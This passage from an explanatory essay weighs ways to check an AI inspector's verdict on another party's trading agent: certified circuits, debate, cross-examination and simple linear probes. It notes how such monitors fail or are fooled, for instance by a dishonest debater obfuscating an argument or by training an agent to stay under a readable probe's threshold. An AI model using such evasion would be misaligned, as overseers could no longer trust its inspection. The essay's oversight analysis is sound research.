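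Hadad and colleagues used existing verification software to find circuits that provably match the network on every image in the chosen region. All their certified circuits passed, and they were not much larger than the sampled ones. But each certified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling, and the software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

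Another option is to accept an estimate, which can be wrong in ways that a proof can't. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) gives a method for calculating a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. The method takes less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. The researchers hope it will help with rare events, B's main concern, but the networks in the paper were untrained.

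#### How far this is from a trading agent

A language model with 8 billion weights is about a million times larger than the networks that find the largest number, and size isn't the only difficulty. If A's agent broke its promise on one deal in 10,000, a certificate of 95.3% accuracy couldn't rule that out, because it would leave 4.7% of deals unaccounted for, 470 times as many as the agent broke. A certificate for tempting deals only would serve B better, but somebody would have to define those deals precisely enough for a program, and "honours the agreement" is harder to define than "the largest of four numbers".

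### Rival inspectors before a weaker judge

B might not need a proof if it could hear from someone with a reason to find mistakes in the inspector's report. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person who couldn't have solved the problem alone decides who won. One inspector could argue that A's agent is sound and the other that it isn't.

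#### What debate can do in theory

A judge with limited time who hears from a single adviser can settle questions whose answers come with a short proof, a class of problems called NP. *AI safety via debate* proves that a debate with many rounds can settle every problem in PSPACE, if both sides play as well as possible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and it is probably much larger than NP. The paper presents these results only as analogies and says real models are unlikely to reach all of PSPACE.

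Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. In their simplest method, called cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step in a long calculation. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge then checks that step alone. For a calculation of s simple yes-or-no steps, the judge reads at most

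log₂(s) + 3

bits. The logarithm covers Bob's message, which says where to look, and the other three bits are the result of that step and its two inputs. For about a million steps (2²⁰), this comes to 23 bits.

The method relies on Bob being able to find the mistake. A dishonest debater can break a problem into parts so that only one part has a wrong answer and neither side can feasibly work out which one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits Barnes with pointing out this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020 and describes the attempts to solve it since. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest side wins with a realistic amount of computation, but only on a narrower class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers more problems by having Bob assign a probability to each part instead of finding the wrong one. This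 works if small errors in the probabilities don't change the overall answer.

B's question is about as unstable as a question can be. The claim that no deal would make the agent break its promise combines a separate claim for each of a vast number of deals, and a single exception makes it false. If the critic has found an exception, it can name the deal and B can run the agent on it, without needing a clever judge. Otherwise, the theory offers B little help.

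#### What happens in experiments

Debate has helped most when the debaters could see something that the judge couldn't. In one common test, the debaters have read a story and the judge sees only what they quote. In such tests, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when nothing was hidden, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. An inspection mixes these cases, because B could look at any activation in A's agent but wouldn't know which ones matter.

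People seem to judge debates better than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested 507 people and several language models on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved the people's judgments but had mixed effects on the models'. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. So B may want a person as judge, which limits how many debates it can run.

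Debate may not be the best format for a weak judge either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse. B's position is closer to the weakest judges', but advisers who cooperate have less reason to expose each other's mistakes.

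#### Why a shared blind spot defeats debate

A debate brings out a fault only if one of the debaters sees it. Suppose again that 5% of unsound policies fall in a blind spot that all the available inspectors share. The critic has nothing to point to in these cases, so the defender wins without having to lie. Even if debate made no other mistakes, B's belief after a pass would be

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.896

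This is just short of the 0.9 that B needs if a breach would cost it 90, and a better judge couldn't raise it.

Discussion can also create agreement on a wrong answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three models answered questions, debated and then voted. Debate did little to improve accuracy, but the groups were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when each model reflected alone. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 group debates that had ended in a wrong answer, and in 65 of them the models had reinforced one another's false assumptions. These models were trying to agree rather than to win, so B should give its two inspectors opposing goals and keep them apart until each has written its case.

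If the judge is also a model, it may share the inspector's blind spot. The critic could then find a real breach and still lose because the judge doesn't recognise it.

### An inspector simple enough for people to examine

B could also use an inspector that people can check directly. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) applies this idea to debates among models. When the models disagree, a classifier much simpler than a language model decides whether to overrule the majority, because a language model would probably share the majority's mistakes. The classifier uses signals from the debate, such as how readily the models changed their positions and whether they introduced new arguments. People can understand these signals, but the classifier can't determine whether any argument is true.

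A simple inspector of A's agent might multiply each activation in one layer by a fixed weight, add the results and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. For a layer with 4,096 activations, this inspector consists of 4,096 weights and one threshold, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A single weighted sum is also too simple to contain a hidden rule that passes only A's agents.

Although the arithmetic is simple, someone still has to show that a high total goes with a plan to break the agreement, and the obvious way is to test the detector on planted faults. The detector also checks for only one pattern in one layer, so it would miss a breach that the agent represents in some other way. And if people can read the inspector, A can read it too and train its agent to stay below the threshold.

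B can work out how much fault-finding ability to give up for an inspector it trusts more. Suppose B is certain that a simple inspector works as claimed, and that this inspector, like a frontier one, passes 95% of sound policies. If the frontier inspector has a miss rate of 20% and B trusts it only 90%, a pass leaves B with a belief of 0.59 that the policy is sound. A pass from the simple inspector would support the same belief if its miss rate were 28%, so 10% doubt about the frontier inspector has the same effect as adding 8 percentage points to its miss rate. If B trusted the frontier inspector only 73%, it should prefer any simple inspector with a miss rate below 41%.

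Nobody has shown that an inspector this simple could reach even 41% on a frontier-size agent. A more promising approach, used in compact proofs and cross-examination, is to have a powerful inspector do the search and the simple program check only what that inspector finds.

### How the five checks compare

| Check | What B learns | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret planted faults | How often the inspector misses faults of the planted kinds | Building dozens of varied, realistic agents and keeping them secret | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
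| Repeatable experiments | Whether the reported results are true of A's network | Access to A's weights and some computing time | Experiments that the inspector didn't run, and whether its conclusions follow |
| Certificates | That a precisely stated property holds for every input covered | A detailed explanation of the network, so far possible only for very small ones | Whether the stated property is what B meant |
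| Debate | Whether a motivated rival can find a mistake | A second capable inspector and a judge's time | Faults that both inspectors miss, and mistakes that neither can locate |
| Simple inspector | Exactly how the inspector reaches its verdict | Much of the ability to detect faults | Anything outside the few patterns it looks for |
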